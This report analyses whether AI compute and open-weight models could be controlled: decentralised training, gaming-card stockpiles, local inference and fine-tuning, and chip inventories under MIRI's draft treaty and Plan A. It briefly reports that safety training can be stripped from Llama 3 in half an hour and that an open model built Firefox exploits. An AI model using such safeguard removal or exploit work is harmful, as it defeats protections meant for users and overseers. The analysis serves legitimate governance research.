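Epoch AI found in December 2025 that decentralised training runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with about fivefold for leading models. If both trends continued, decentralised training would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doesn't expect that, because somebody has to supply the hardware. It looked at two earlier networks to judge how much people might contribute.

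Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins on people's own computers, reached 2.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s at its peak. Over 100 days, that would come to about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, similar to the total for GPT-4 and 40 times the total for Covenant-72B. This assumes no losses, and protein simulations divide into independent jobs far more easily than training does. The world's gaming cards have a combined rated speed of very roughly 6 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, so even Folding@home, the most successful volunteer computing project, gathered the equivalent of only about 0.04% of them.

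The other was Bitcoin, whose mining equipment Epoch AI values at $30 billion. That would pay for a data centre of about a gigawatt, enough for a training run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Bitcoin's specialised mining machines can't train AI models, so this is evidence of how much money a decentralised network can attract when it pays its members. A network training an AI model would reach that scale only if its members expected to earn a great deal from the model, and it isn't clear how they would if its weights were public.

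From these cases, Epoch AI concluded that decentralised networks could grow between 30 and 3,000 times, but would probably not catch up with the leading developers this decade. The evidence from 2026 is consistent with this. A 20-fold increase over the largest runs of 2025 would bring them to about 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2026. Covenant-72B, in March, used a twentieth of that, and Orion-100B used much less compute than Covenant-72B, although it is a larger model.

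A monopolist should worry more about accelerators in small data centres than about volunteers. About 4 million H100-equivalents belonged to smaller cloud companies and unidentified customers at the end of 2025. If the owners of a tenth of them worked together for 100 days, at the fifth of rated speed that Covenant-72B achieved:

400,000 × 989 trillion FLOP/s × 0.2 × 8.64 million seconds ≈ 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP

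That is more than Grok 4 took. Having many participants would reduce its value, perhaps severalfold, and the owners would lose 100 days of rental income. Still, the techniques for such a run largely exist, and it hasn't happened because nobody has assembled the hardware. The monopoly itself might change that, since cloud companies that now rent to leading developers would have more reason to pool their chips if those developers, or a government, shut them out.

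### Stockpiled gaming cards

Someone could also bring consumer hardware together and link it properly. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, studied this possibility in IAPS's *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, which probably dates from 2024, since it cites the US budget request for fiscal 2025. The study asks how many high-end gaming cards Chinese organisations could accumulate by 2035 and what they could train with them. It considers three scenarios:

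- In the baseline, the buyers import cards legally and try not to provoke stricter controls. IAPS thought this likely if the US largely succeeded in holding back Chinese chipmaking and left its rules on consumer cards alone.
- In the massive-investment scenario, they spend heavily and keep broad access to the market. IAPS considered this implausible, because the US would react, and used it as an upper bound.
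- In the improved-enforcement scenario, they can buy fewer cards legally and have to smuggle others.

IAPS found that a well-funded effort could gather hundreds of thousands or even millions of gaming cards over ten years, and that better enforcement would cut that number to about a third. High-end gaming cards cost less than a tenth as much as data-centre GPUs and offered three to six times the rated speed per dollar. But IAPS estimated that data-centre GPUs would train large models about three times faster than gaming cards in 2025 and five times faster in 2035. It judged that practical problems, such as drivers and the shape of the cards, were manageable with enough engineering.

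A threefold speed disadvantage does little to stop someone from training an advanced model on gaming cards. If each card ran at a third the speed of an H100 operating at half its rated speed, a hundred thousand cards could perform GPT-4's 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in about two weeks, and a million could match Grok 4's total in about five weeks. The study similarly concluded, for the models of its day, that a stockpile could quickly replicate GPT-4 and, within five years, reach the computation that IAPS expected for GPT-5, but would still fall behind the leading developers.

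IAPS wrote that interest in gaming cards would depend mainly on whether China had alternatives, and it soon had both Huawei's chips and smuggled ones. Smuggled chips make up roughly a third of the country's computing power, by the median estimate in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). An organisation that can get either kind has little reason to buy gaming cards in bulk. IAPS's forecast for GPT-5 is harder to check, because OpenAI released the model in August 2025 without saying how much computation it used to train it.

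The threefold estimate now seems to understate the gap between gaming cards and data-centre chips. An H100's rated 16-bit speed is nearly five times that of an RTX 5090, the best gaming card of 2025, and a B200's is about 12 times. Gaming cards' slower memory and weaker links between cards would probably widen the gap in training. IAPS expected data-centre chips to pull ahead, and they seem to have done so sooner than it forecast.

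A monopolist that cut off Huawei's chips, smuggled accelerators and foreign cloud services would change the incentives IAPS described, because gaming cards would become the best hardware many people could still get. When IAPS wrote, Chinese workshops were already adding memory to gaming cards and adapting them for data centres, and resellers were stockpiling them. Collecting a million high-end cards from existing owners would still be hard. If about 4 million are in use worldwide, as estimated earlier, the buyer would need a quarter of them.

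### Phones and home computers

Plan A estimates, according to Astral Codex Ten, that a project would have to link 5–10% of the world's existing phones and computers to train a single frontier model, allowing for their slow connections and small memories. Astral Codex Ten doesn't give the model size, training time or efficiency that the estimate assumes.

The earlier estimate put the total stock of consumer devices at about 25 million H100-equivalents, so 5–10% of them would be 1.25 to 2.5 million. If they ran day and night for 100 days at 5% of their rated speed, they would perform between 5 × 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ FLOP, which is one to two times Grok 4's total. By this rough estimate, Plan A's figure is reasonable for a model of that generation if the devices can reach 5% of their rated speed. They might not, since no published run has trained a large model on phones and few phones could run at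 full load for 100 days. Leading models have also advanced since Grok 4, and matching a larger training run would take a higher percentage of devices.

The percentage depends even more on which devices take part. Those 4 million high-end gaming cards have about as much computing power as 700,000 H100s. At the same 5% efficiency, they would perform 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days, more than half of Grok 4's total, though they make up less than a thousandth of the world's phones and computers. But a project that relied on phones would need hundreds of millions of them.

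Astral Codex Ten argues that even the Chinese government could not enlist 5–10% of the world's computers secretly, "so we're fine". The argument works for a treaty, whose members could notice the project early and respond together. It is less reassuring for a monopolist, which would have to stop the project as well as notice it, possibly inside a country that it doesn't control. A government could instead openly ask its citizens to lend their computers, but it would have much easier ways to get the same computing power, starting with the accelerators in its own data centres.

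## What can people run and modify on hardware they already own?

People who can't train an advanced model can still run one. Companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta publish the weights of some of their models for anyone to download. The best of these open-weight models that fit on a gaming card are roughly as capable as the leading commercial models of six months to a year earlier. Owners of these cards can also retrain the models for particular tasks, often on the same card, but they can't run hundreds of copies at a useful speed.

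### Why running a model takes less hardware

Training a model takes about 6 operations per parameter for each token of text, over trillions of tokens. Running the finished model takes about 2 operations per parameter for each token it reads or writes. A 1,000-token answer from a 27-billion-parameter model therefore takes 54 trillion operations, which an RTX 5090 at its rated speed can do in about a quarter of a second.

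The usual limit is memory. Running a model doesn't require the update and running averages that a chip stores during training, so most of the memory goes to the weights:

weights in gigabytes = parameters in billions × bits per weight ÷ 8

30 × 4 ÷ 8 = 15 gigabytes

The 4-bit weights of a 30-billion-parameter model thus fit on a 24-gigabyte gaming card. The software also needs memory for a cache of the text so far, so that it doesn't have to reprocess all of it for each new token. Epoch AI allows about 7 gigabytes for the cache when the text is 8,000 tokens long, and about 2 more for other overheads. By this estimate, an RTX 4090, which has 24 gigabytes, can run a model of up to about 27 billion parameters, and an RTX 5090 can run one of up to about 40 billion.

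Memory speed matters too, because the chip has to read through the weights again for every token it writes. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) gives the example of a 40-gigabyte model with 70 billion parameters. A MacBook whose memory delivers 546 gigabytes a second could read it at most 13 or 14 times a second, and in practice writes 8 to 12 tokens a second. Gaming cards have faster memory. Intelligibberish (2026), a blog that compares open models, reports more than 30 tokens a second for Google's 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 on a 24-gigabyte card. At that speed, the 1,000-token answer takes about half a minute, and the card's processors spend most of that time waiting for memory.

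### How stronger models came to fit on a desktop

The most expensive MacBook Pro had 128 gigabytes of memory in May 2024 and the same amount two years later. Over that period, according to *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop*, the best score of any open-weight model it could run rose from 10 to 47 on the Intelligence Index, a combined measure from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Nearly all of that improvement came from the models rather than the hardware.

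Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits. Developers usually publish weights at 16 bits, so storing them at 4 cuts the memory they need to a quarter, with little loss of quality. *Qwen3.8-27B-MixedInt4-AutoRound*, a post on Nvidia's developer forum, reports that a 4-bit version of a model from Alibaba's Qwen team scores 82.9% on the MMLU exam, against 83.5% for the original. Some people mix precisions to shrink models further. One developer fit DeepSeek V4 Flash, which has 284 billion parameters, into 81 gigabytes by storing most of its weights at about 2 bits and the sensitive parts at 8.

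Distillation trains a small model on the output of a larger one. In January 2025, DeepSeek trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5 32B on reasoning written by its own R1 model, which is about 20 times larger. In Epoch AI's data, the distilled model scores 62% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, while Alibaba's own version scores 47%. The distilled model needs no more memory than Alibaba's version, so the only drawback for users is the time it spends reasoning.

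A mixture-of-experts model divides most of its weights into groups, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has 117 billion parameters but uses 5.1 billion per token. It generates 40 to 60 tokens a second on a laptop that runs a conventional 70-billion-parameter model at about 10. Its release in August 2025 raised the best score among models the laptop could run from 14 to 33. All the experts still have to be in memory, so this design suits desktops with plenty of fairly slow memory better than gaming cards. Smaller mixture-of-experts models do fit on a gaming card, though, and run very fast. Intelligibberish reports 100 to 130 tokens a second on an RTX 3090 or 4090 for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which uses 3 billion parameters per token.

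### How far one gaming card is behind the frontier

In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open models that run on a single top gaming card trailed the best models anywhere by 6 to 12 months. It capped model size for each generation of card, at 28 billion parameters for the RTX 4090 and 40 billion for the RTX 5090, and identified the strongest open models under each cap. It then fitted one trend line to those models' scores and another to the frontier models' scores, and measured the average lag in months between the two. The lag was 6.3 months on the Intelligence Index, 7.3 and 7.4 months on two exams, and 12.4 months on LM Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers.

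For example, OpenAI's o1 scored 75% on GPQA Diamond in December 2024, and EXAONE 4.0 32B, from the South Korean company LG, scored 74% the following July.

Epoch AI warns that the real lag may be longer, because developers of small models are more likely to tune them to particular tests. Its allowance of 8,000 tokens is also tight for reasoning models, which often write 20,000 tokens before finishing. But the lag could also be shorter, because Epoch AI counted only models that fit entirely in the card's own memory, and owners who accept slower answers can run larger ones.

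This is still Epoch AI's latest figure for gaming cards. The newer estimates in *Open-weight models*, a collection of Epoch AI's research up to November 2026, cover open models of any size, most of which are too big for one card. Open models trailed closed ones by an average of four months in the first part of 2026, and by six to seven months in cyber capabilities in October.

A comparison by Qwen suggests that the lag for models that run on a single card hasn't grown much. Its Qwen3.8-27B, available by August 2026, scores 73% on a test of work in a computer terminal, while Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released that February, scores 78%. On GPQA Diamond they are two points apart. Qwen3.8-27B leads on SWE-bench Pro, a programming test, by 61.7% to 53.4%, but Qwen corrected faulty tasks before testing its own model and used the published score for Opus. On Humanity's Last Exam, which covers obscure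 academic knowledge, Qwen3.8-27B scores only 31% to Opus's 40%. This is expected, because a model with 27 billion parameters can't store as many facts as a much larger one.

### The strongest models for each kind of machine

Artificial Analysis also publishes a Progress Index, which combines many tests into one number. The table gives scores from November 2026, from Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Small Open Source AI Models (4B-40B)* and *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models (>150B)*. The desktop speed comes from rapid-mlx's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next-4bit*, which describes tests on a Mac Studio with 256 gigabytes of memory.

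| Hardware | Model | Parameters (used per token) | Weights at 4 bits | Progress Index | Tokens per second |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One gaming card | Nanbeige4.3-33B | 33 billion (all) | 17 GB | 306 | About 30, judging by Gemma 4 |
| One gaming card | Qwen3.8-27B | 27 billion (all) | 14 GB | 303 | About 30, judging by Gemma 4 |
| Large-memory desktop | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 180 billion (6 billion) | 90 GB | 320 | 20–26 |
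| Large-memory desktop | GLM-5.3-Flash | 320 billion (18 billion) | 160 GB | 319 | Not measured on a desktop |
| Small server | Tencent Hy4 | 774 billion (50 billion) | 387 GB | 327 | 93 from a cloud service |
| Small server | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 552 billion (16 billion) | 276 GB | 324 | 163 from a cloud service |
| Several linked servers | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion (104 billion) | 1,400 GB | 341 | 31 from a cloud service |

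A small server here means four to eight data-centre accelerators. GLM 5.2, which is about the size of Tencent Hy4, needs eight Nvidia H200s at 8-bit precision or four at 4-bit, according to the cloud company Yotta Labs (2026). Such a server costs well over $100,000, which a small company can afford but most hobbyists can't.

The best single-card model is 35 points behind Kimi K3.1 Pro, which needs over 80 times as much memory. Longer reasoning makes a similar difference. Qwen3.8-27B scores 303 at its highest reasoning setting and 262 with reasoning turned off. In *Bench maxed*, a discussion on the model's download page, one user complains that the high default setting inflates the scores and makes the model think for a very long time. Long reasoning times matter more at home than in a data centre, because 20,000 tokens take about 11 minutes at 30 tokens a second.

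The larger desktop models may also be less of an improvement than the table suggests. When rapid-mlx compared 4-bit versions of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and Qwen3.8-27B with reasoning turned off, it found no significant difference on four short tests, and the 27-billion-parameter model ran faster.

Closed models are still ahead of all of these. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 53 on the September 2026 version of Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, while GLM-5.3-Flash scored 42. But open models can already do serious work. Epoch AI used the full-size GLM-5.3, which would run on a small server, to turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes. It did this for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

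Owners are also finding ways around the memory limit. Local Model Watch's *DeepSeek-V4.1-FlashをRTX 4090 1枚で実行* (2026) describes how the company Axel Labs ran DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on one RTX 4090 by keeping most of the weights in the computer's main memory. The start-up Edge0 (2026) reports running a 145-billion-parameter model on a laptop at over 80 tokens a second, using 29 gigabytes of memory. Ferreira's *Colibrì proof-of-concept gains frontier-level 1.5-TB AI model* (2026) describes software that runs a 1.5-terabyte model with 25 gigabytes of memory by reading weights from disk as needed. This is very slow, because if a model uses 40 billion parameters per token at 4 bits, a disk that reads 7 gigabytes a second takes about 3 seconds for each token.

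### Changing a model after downloading it

Fine-tuning is further training that adapts a finished model to its new owner's purposes. The ordinary method takes as much memory as any other training. At 16 bytes per parameter, a 27-billion-parameter model would need 432 gigabytes of memory, which would take 14 RTX 5090s.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Edward Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021, avoids most of this. It leaves each original table of weights, W, unchanged and trains two much narrower tables, A and B, whose product it adds to W:

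W′ = W + BA

If W has 5,120 rows and 5,120 columns, it contains 26 million numbers, while an A and B that are 16 numbers wide contain 164,000 between them, or 0.6% as many. In 2023, Tim Dettmers and colleagues combined LoRA with 4-bit weights and fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model in 24 hours on a single 48-gigabyte card. For a 27-billion-parameter model, the 4-bit weights would take 13.5 gigabytes and training A and B would take about 3 more, which leaves room on a gaming card to process the training text.

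Fine-tuning can improve a model a lot for very little money. In early 2025, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues made s1-32B by training Qwen2.5 32B on 1,000 problems with worked reasoning from Google's Gemini. This took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, which would cost tens of dollars to rent. s1-32B scores about 60% on GPQA Diamond in Epoch AI's data, almost as much as DeepSeek's distilled version of Qwen2.5 32B, which was trained on 800,000 examples. But Muennighoff's team needed a stronger model to write the reasoning. If a monopolist refused outsiders access to its models, they would have to use the best open models for this instead.

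Reinforcement learning requires only problems whose answers a program can check, not a stronger model, but it takes more computation. In 2025, a Berkeley team used it to raise a 1.5-billion-parameter model's score on a mathematics competition from 29% to 43%. The run took 3,800 hours of A100 time, worth about $4,500. Judging by the chips' rated speeds, one RTX 5090 would take nearly eight months to do the same work. Larger models require far more computation. Prime Intellect used 512 H200s to turn GLM-4.5-Air, a Chinese open model, into INTELLECT-3.

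INTELLECT-3 now scores 221 on the Progress Index, according to Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Medium Open Source AI Models (40B-150B)*. That is far below the best models released a year later that run on a single card. So far, people outside the big developers have gotten larger gains in models' general ability by waiting for the next release than by improving the last one. If a monopolist stopped new releases, these people would have to rely on their own improvements.

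Owners can also make a model smaller. The Spanish company Multiverse Computing cut gpt-oss-120b from 117 to 59 billion parameters, and its score fell from 240 to 224. At 4 bits per parameter, the smaller version takes 29 gigabytes instead of the original's 58, which is close to the memory capacity of one gaming card.

Removing a model's safeguards is easier still. Dmitrii Volkov showed in 2024 that half an hour on a single GPU could strip the safety training from the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3. A company that runs its own model can add filters, watch how people use it and ban customers, but it can do none of this once the weights are on someone else's computer.

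### What one machine can't do

A data centre runs models much more efficiently than a desktop because it serves many users together. Each time a chip reads the weights, it writes the next token for hundreds of people. NVIDIA reports over 16,000 tokens a second from each GPU in a rack of 72 running Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. The Mac Studio writes about 20 tokens a second with the same model when the text is long. At these speeds, the rack would produce a day of the Mac Studio's output in about a second and a half.

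Long documents slow a desktop down further. The Mac Studio took just over three minutes to process a 32,000-token prompt before producing any output. An AI agent working on a large codebase may have to process that much text many times a day.

An owner can also run several agents at once. On Nvidia's DGX Spark, a desktop with 128 gigabytes of memory, the 4-bit Qwen3.8-27B leaves room for a cache of about 2.5 million tokens, according to *Qwen3.8-27B-MixedInt4-AutoRound*. That is enough for 80 agents with 32,000 tokens each, but all 80 would share the speed of one small machine.

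This also reduces what all gaming cards could do together. If each of the roughly 4 million high-end cards in use ran one conversation at 30 tokens a second, they would generate 120 million tokens a second in total. About 7,500 of NVIDIA's rack GPUs could match that, which suggests that a modest data centre could do as much of this work as millions of gaming cards. The comparison is rough, because the models differ and each owner could serve several agents at once.

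AI research is harder still on a single machine, because researchers have to train models to test their ideas. One RTX 5090 running at half its rated speed for a month performs about 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Covenant-72B, the decentralised training run of March 2026, used nearly 2,000 times as much.

### Why nobody can call the weights back

Training a recent open-weight model costs more than $100 million, according to Astral Codex Ten, but anyone who downloads it pays only for the download and the hardware to run it. Existing chips would therefore matter even if nobody outside the monopoly could train a leading model again.

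The files are also small enough to copy easily. The 4-bit version of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next is 105 gigabytes, which takes less than two and a half hours to download at 100 megabits a second and fits on a cheap portable drive. Its licence lets people modify the weights and pass them on, and other groups routinely do. Rapid-mlx, for example, publishes a converted version, and Unsloth publishes a copy of the smaller model as *Qwen3.8-27B-FP8*. A government could order websites to remove these files, but that would not affect copies that people had already saved, and a model can run on a computer that never goes online. Even Plan A, which would ban the training of new open-weight models, would not involve tracking down existing ones.

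If a monopolist stopped new releases, everyone else would therefore keep the models they already had and could build on them. Going by Epoch AI's May 2026 estimate, owners of small servers would start about four months behind the best commercial models. People with one gaming card would probably start six months to a year behind.

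## Could existing AI chips be found and counted?

A government could probably account for most of the AI accelerators on its own territory within a few months, because large data centres are hard to hide and chipmakers know who their customers are. Finding the last few percent would take much longer, and a few percent of the world's accelerators is equivalent to hundreds of thousands of H100s. Consumer devices leave so few records that neither MIRI's draft treaty nor Plan A proposes counting them.

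### How an inventory would work

An inventory begins with the number of chips factories have made. An AI accelerator combines a processor with stacks of fast memory in a special package. TSMC dominates both processor manufacturing and packaging, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the memory, according to Koopmanschap and Barten's *How to Catch a GPU* (2026). With these companies' records, an enforcer could estimate production separately from the number of processors, memory stacks and packages, and check whether the three estimates agree.

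Memory records give a more exact count of chips than wafer records do. An H100 uses five stacks of memory, so five million stacks are enough for a million H100s. A silicon wafer holds about 60 H100 processors, but some don't work. If the enforcer assumes 80% work when the true figure is 82%, its count will be 2.4% too low.

The enforcer then has to match the chips to buyers. Scher and colleagues would collect several years of sales records from chipmakers, distributors and the firms that build chips into servers, such as Dell and Supermicro. These records identify the first buyer, who may have resold the chips since. The enforcer would therefore also require owners to declare their holdings, send inspectors to check, and subtract any chips that owners could prove they had destroyed. It would have to investigate whatever was left:

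unexplained chips = chips made − unsold − confirmed by inspectors − certified destroyed

Suppose a company's records show that it made 1,000,000 accelerators. It still has 20,000 in its warehouses, inspectors have confirmed 930,000 at declared sites, and owners have certificates for 35,000 destroyed chips. That leaves 15,000 unaccounted for. But if the production records could be off by up to 2%, the company made between 980,000 and 1,020,000 chips, and the number unaccounted for is anywhere from −5,000 to 35,000. (A negative number would mean that inspectors had found chips that the production records left out.) Inspectors couldn't tell from these figures whether someone was hiding 15,000 accelerators, enough to repeat GPT-4's training computation in about a month, or none.

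Serial numbers would help a great deal. If the maker logged the serial number of every chip it shipped, the enforcer could look for 15,000 particular chips, and errors in estimating how many processors worked would no longer matter. Inspectors would have to read the numbers electronically, since anyone can swap a label on a box. An American monopolist would have no such log for Huawei's chips.

Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) calls the unexplained difference "material unaccounted for". The agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb. At a plant that processes 8,000 kilograms a year, a 1% measurement error is 80 kilograms, enough for about ten bombs, so inspectors also rely on seals, cameras and surprise visits. Chips are easier to count because they are separate objects, whereas a reprocessing plant handles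 much of its plutonium as a liquid. But inspectors can't detect chips by their radiation, and there are many more places to look. The IAEA monitors over 700 declared nuclear facilities, according to Scher and colleagues, while Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centres that draw more than 100 kilowatts.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* is an outsider's attempt to inventory the chips in China and those that Chinese companies rent abroad. It had to rely on company filings, news reports and simulations.

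| Source of computing power | Best estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

A second analyst at ChinaTalk also arrived at about 2.8 million, by working backwards from the computing power that Chinese AI models would need. Even so, ChinaTalk is confident of the total only to within a factor of ten. A government that could demand company records would be able to estimate the first two rows of the table much more accurately. It would have more trouble counting smuggled chips, because their sellers avoid keeping records, and rented chips, unless it could also question the cloud companies.

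### MIRI's timetable

Article V of MIRI's draft treaty applies to any cluster of chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents of capacity. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each country must find and inventory all such clusters on its territory and bring them into facilities that it has declared to an international technical body. It must submit a register of the chips' locations, types, quantities, serial numbers and network links by the same deadline, and update it at least every 90 days. Countries must also give 14 days' notice before anyone moves chips, and wait for approval.

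Broken chips count as working until the technical body certifies their destruction. Owners may not destroy chips unsupervised or sell the parts without permission. Otherwise, an owner could report working chips as burnt out and keep them, or repair broken ones later. In the example above, owners wrote off 35,000 chips, more than twice the number left unexplained.

If Anyone Builds It, the website for a book by two MIRI researchers, explains the choice of 16 H100s as the threshold. That many could perform 10²² FLOP, where the treaty starts requiring approval for a training run, in about a week, but would need two years to reach 10²⁴, where it bans training runs. They also cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists own that many. With newer chips, a single server can exceed the threshold, since its eight B200s count as 2.5 H100s each, or 20 in total.

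Appendix D of the draft describes how authorities would find the clusters, largest first:

- those above 10,000 H100-equivalents on day 1
- those above 1,000 by day 10
- those above 100 by day 100
- the rest, down to 16, within two years.

This conflicts with Article V, which gives countries 120 days for everything. The two-year figure seems more realistic for clusters that could fit in an office. For a single H100, the appendix lists the time needed as "never". *If Anyone Builds It* would leave such "loose" chips unregistered, predicting that few will remain after countries have dealt with the clusters.

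Scher and colleagues expect authorities to register most chips early, because most are in a small number of large facilities. They base their estimate of facility sizes on a dataset of over 500 AI supercomputers that Konstantin Pilz and colleagues compiled in 2025. But Pilz's team estimated that the dataset captured only 10–20% of the world's capacity. Large sites attract more publicity, so the missing 80–90% probably includes a disproportionate number of small clusters. The chips may therefore be less concentrated than Scher and colleagues assume. Five companies own most of the capacity, but a company can spread its chips over many sites.

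Owners could also break up their clusters before the deadline. Someone with 100,000 H100s could divide them into 6,250 groups of 16, each too small to require declaration. Article V forbids this, but inspectors would have to discover it from old sales records. *If Anyone Builds It* acknowledges that a staged timetable makes the problem worse by giving owners of small clusters longer to prepare. It points out that earlier treaties accepted similar limits, such as the 1963 test ban, which left out underground nuclear tests because they were hard to detect.

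### What different kinds of evidence can find

Records and declarations are useful when people are honest or careless. An enforcer needs other evidence to find chips that an owner is trying to hide, and most of that evidence depends on the size of the site.

| Evidence | 100-megawatt site (about 100,000 H100s) | A few racks (about 100 H100s) | One gaming PC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Customer records | Strong | Useful unless someone has resold the chips | Very weak |
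| Electricity use | Strong if the site uses the public grid | Looks like an ordinary business | Looks like a small heater |
| Satellite and thermal images | Strong | Useless | Useless |
| Inspections | Conclusive | Conclusive, but inspectors need an address | Requires searching a home |
| Intelligence and interviews | Strong, since many people know about it | Occasionally useful | Very weak |
| Whistleblowers | Likely, given hundreds of staff | Possible | Unlikely |

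Satellite images reveal data centres mostly through their cooling equipment. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, 10,000 H100s give off about 10 megawatts of heat and need large cooling towers or water-cooled chillers. The building can be as small as 2,000 square metres, and only about 3% of American commercial buildings under 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a tower on such a small building is suspicious. At 1,000 H100s, the cooling units look like those of a hospital or supermarket. A hundred H100s fit in a 12-metre shipping container with ordinary air conditioning.

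The limit of about 10 megawatts comes from a program that Joshua Clymer wrote to recognise data centres in satellite images. It found every site above 10 megawatts in its test sample and missed all four smaller ones. The sample was small, and intelligence agencies can probably do better than a single open-source project.

Electricity records have similar limits. AI training draws a lot of power at a steady rate, but so do aluminium smelters, cold stores and cryptocurrency mines. The United States has 137 known cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of over 10 gigawatts, and any of them might hide an AI cluster. Scher and colleagues would send inspectors to places like these, including every aluminium smelter, because a data centre is unmistakable from the inside. An owner who generates power on site can avoid the electricity company's records.

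Intercepting a site's communications would miss the heavy traffic of a training run, which stays inside the building. Sensors that pick up vibration from fans and compressors can confirm a suspicion, especially about an underground site, but someone has to place them nearby. People are a better source, because a large data centre needs electricians, cooling engineers and equipment suppliers as well as AI researchers, and any of them might talk. But a site with a hundred chips might need only two or three people.

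Koopmanschap and Barten surveyed eight proposals for international AI agreements and found that the proposals focused more on supervising known chips than on finding hidden ones. Six of the eight included satellite surveillance, and two had no method for detecting hidden facilities. They concluded that detection would be the first part of any agreement to fail as dangerous AI came to require less hardware. They also judged that nobody can rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if the owners actively conceal them.

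MIRI expects to find much smaller clusters because it counts on governments to search their own territory, using sales records, interviews and the police. A monopolist could do the same at home. In a country that refused to cooperate, it would have to rely on satellites, spies and its own companies' sales records, so it could expect to miss most sites below about 10,000 H100-equivalents. How many chips it could find therefore depends as much on its power abroad as on its technology.

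### Plan A's 98.5%

The AI Futures Project is more optimistic. According to Astral Codex Ten, Plan A's Covert Project Supplement estimates that the United States and China could track down 98.5% of existing AI chips. It argues that most of the chips are in giant data centres that each use a power plant's worth of electricity, and that the two governments could trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. This is a good reason to expect a high percentage, but it would support 95% about as well as 98.5%, and Astral Codex Ten doesn't give the calculation behind the figure.

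Astral Codex Ten uses the 1.5% figure both for existing chips in general and for China's chips in particular. At the end of 2025, 1.5% of the world's stock was about 300,000 H100-equivalents, while 1.5% of the stock in China, including smuggled chips, was about 27,000.

Plan A's figure of 1.5% hidden seems to refer to China's chips. In one branch of its scenario, the covert project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents when the world has 200 million. If the 1.5% were a share of the world's chips, the project would have 3 million. But 500,000 is 1.5% of 33 million, which would be a sixth of the world's total and a plausible, if rather high, share for China. A treaty between two rivals can reasonably focus on what each might hide from the other, but a monopolist would need the worldwide figure, because chips hidden in any country could support a competitor.

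Public information isn't enough to trace 98.5% of AI chips worldwide. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. They think further work could trace much of the remaining 4.5 million, leaving around a million unaccounted for. About 95% would then be traced.

Tracing a chip to its owner doesn't reveal which building it is in. Epoch AI's catalogue of the largest data centres covers about 15% of the world's AI chips, though a government could ask owners where many of the others are. By the late 2020s, when Plan A's agreement would begin, the million chips missing today would be a much smaller share of the total. Whether 98.5% was realistic would then depend on how many more chips had gone missing in the meantime.

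### Chips that have already gone missing

Smuggling is the best available test of these estimates, because smugglers are already hiding chips from a government that wants to find them. Epoch AI combined two calculations to get its median of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents. The first adds up the chips in known cases, about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusts for false allegations and undetected smuggling, which gives a median of 530,000. The second multiplies the number of dealers in China by their likely sales, which gives 700,000.

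The largest unknown is how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI considers detection rates from 10% to 80% and says there isn't enough evidence to tell which is right. A single case can therefore change the estimates a lot. ChinaTalk raised its estimate of smuggling in 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100-equivalents after prosecutors announced charges against people linked to the server maker Supermicro.

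In that case, prosecutors accused three people, including a co-founder of Supermicro, of conspiring to divert servers worth $2.5 billion to China. China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026) reports that the scheme began around October 2023 and that the charges came in March 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* reports that one of the three, a contractor, pleaded guilty in October 2026 and that the co-founder denies the charges. Epoch AI estimates that the case involved about 80,000 chips, equivalent to 141,000 H100s.

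Prosecutors say the company that bought the servers had no capacity to store or use so many. Under a treaty like MIRI's, it would have had to declare them, and inspectors would soon have noticed they were missing. An inventory would probably have exposed the scheme much sooner than the two and a half years it took to bring charges, but it would not have shown where in China the servers had gone.

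Even a manufacturer inspecting a known customer may be unable to account for all of its chips. Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs between 2023 and November 2025, but Nvidia catalogued only about 86,000 at the company's sites. The missing 50,000, more than a third of the total, would be equivalent to about 111,000 H100s. It is unclear where they went. Epoch AI includes them among the chips that smugglers may have taken to China, but allows for the possibility that none went there.

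Customer records are also weaker evidence than Plan A's argument suggests, because smugglers use buyers who look legitimate. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* describes prosecutions involving respectable-looking companies, shipments through Southeast Asia and relabelled goods. Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China* reports another case, in which the authorities arrested the owner of a Californian technology company.

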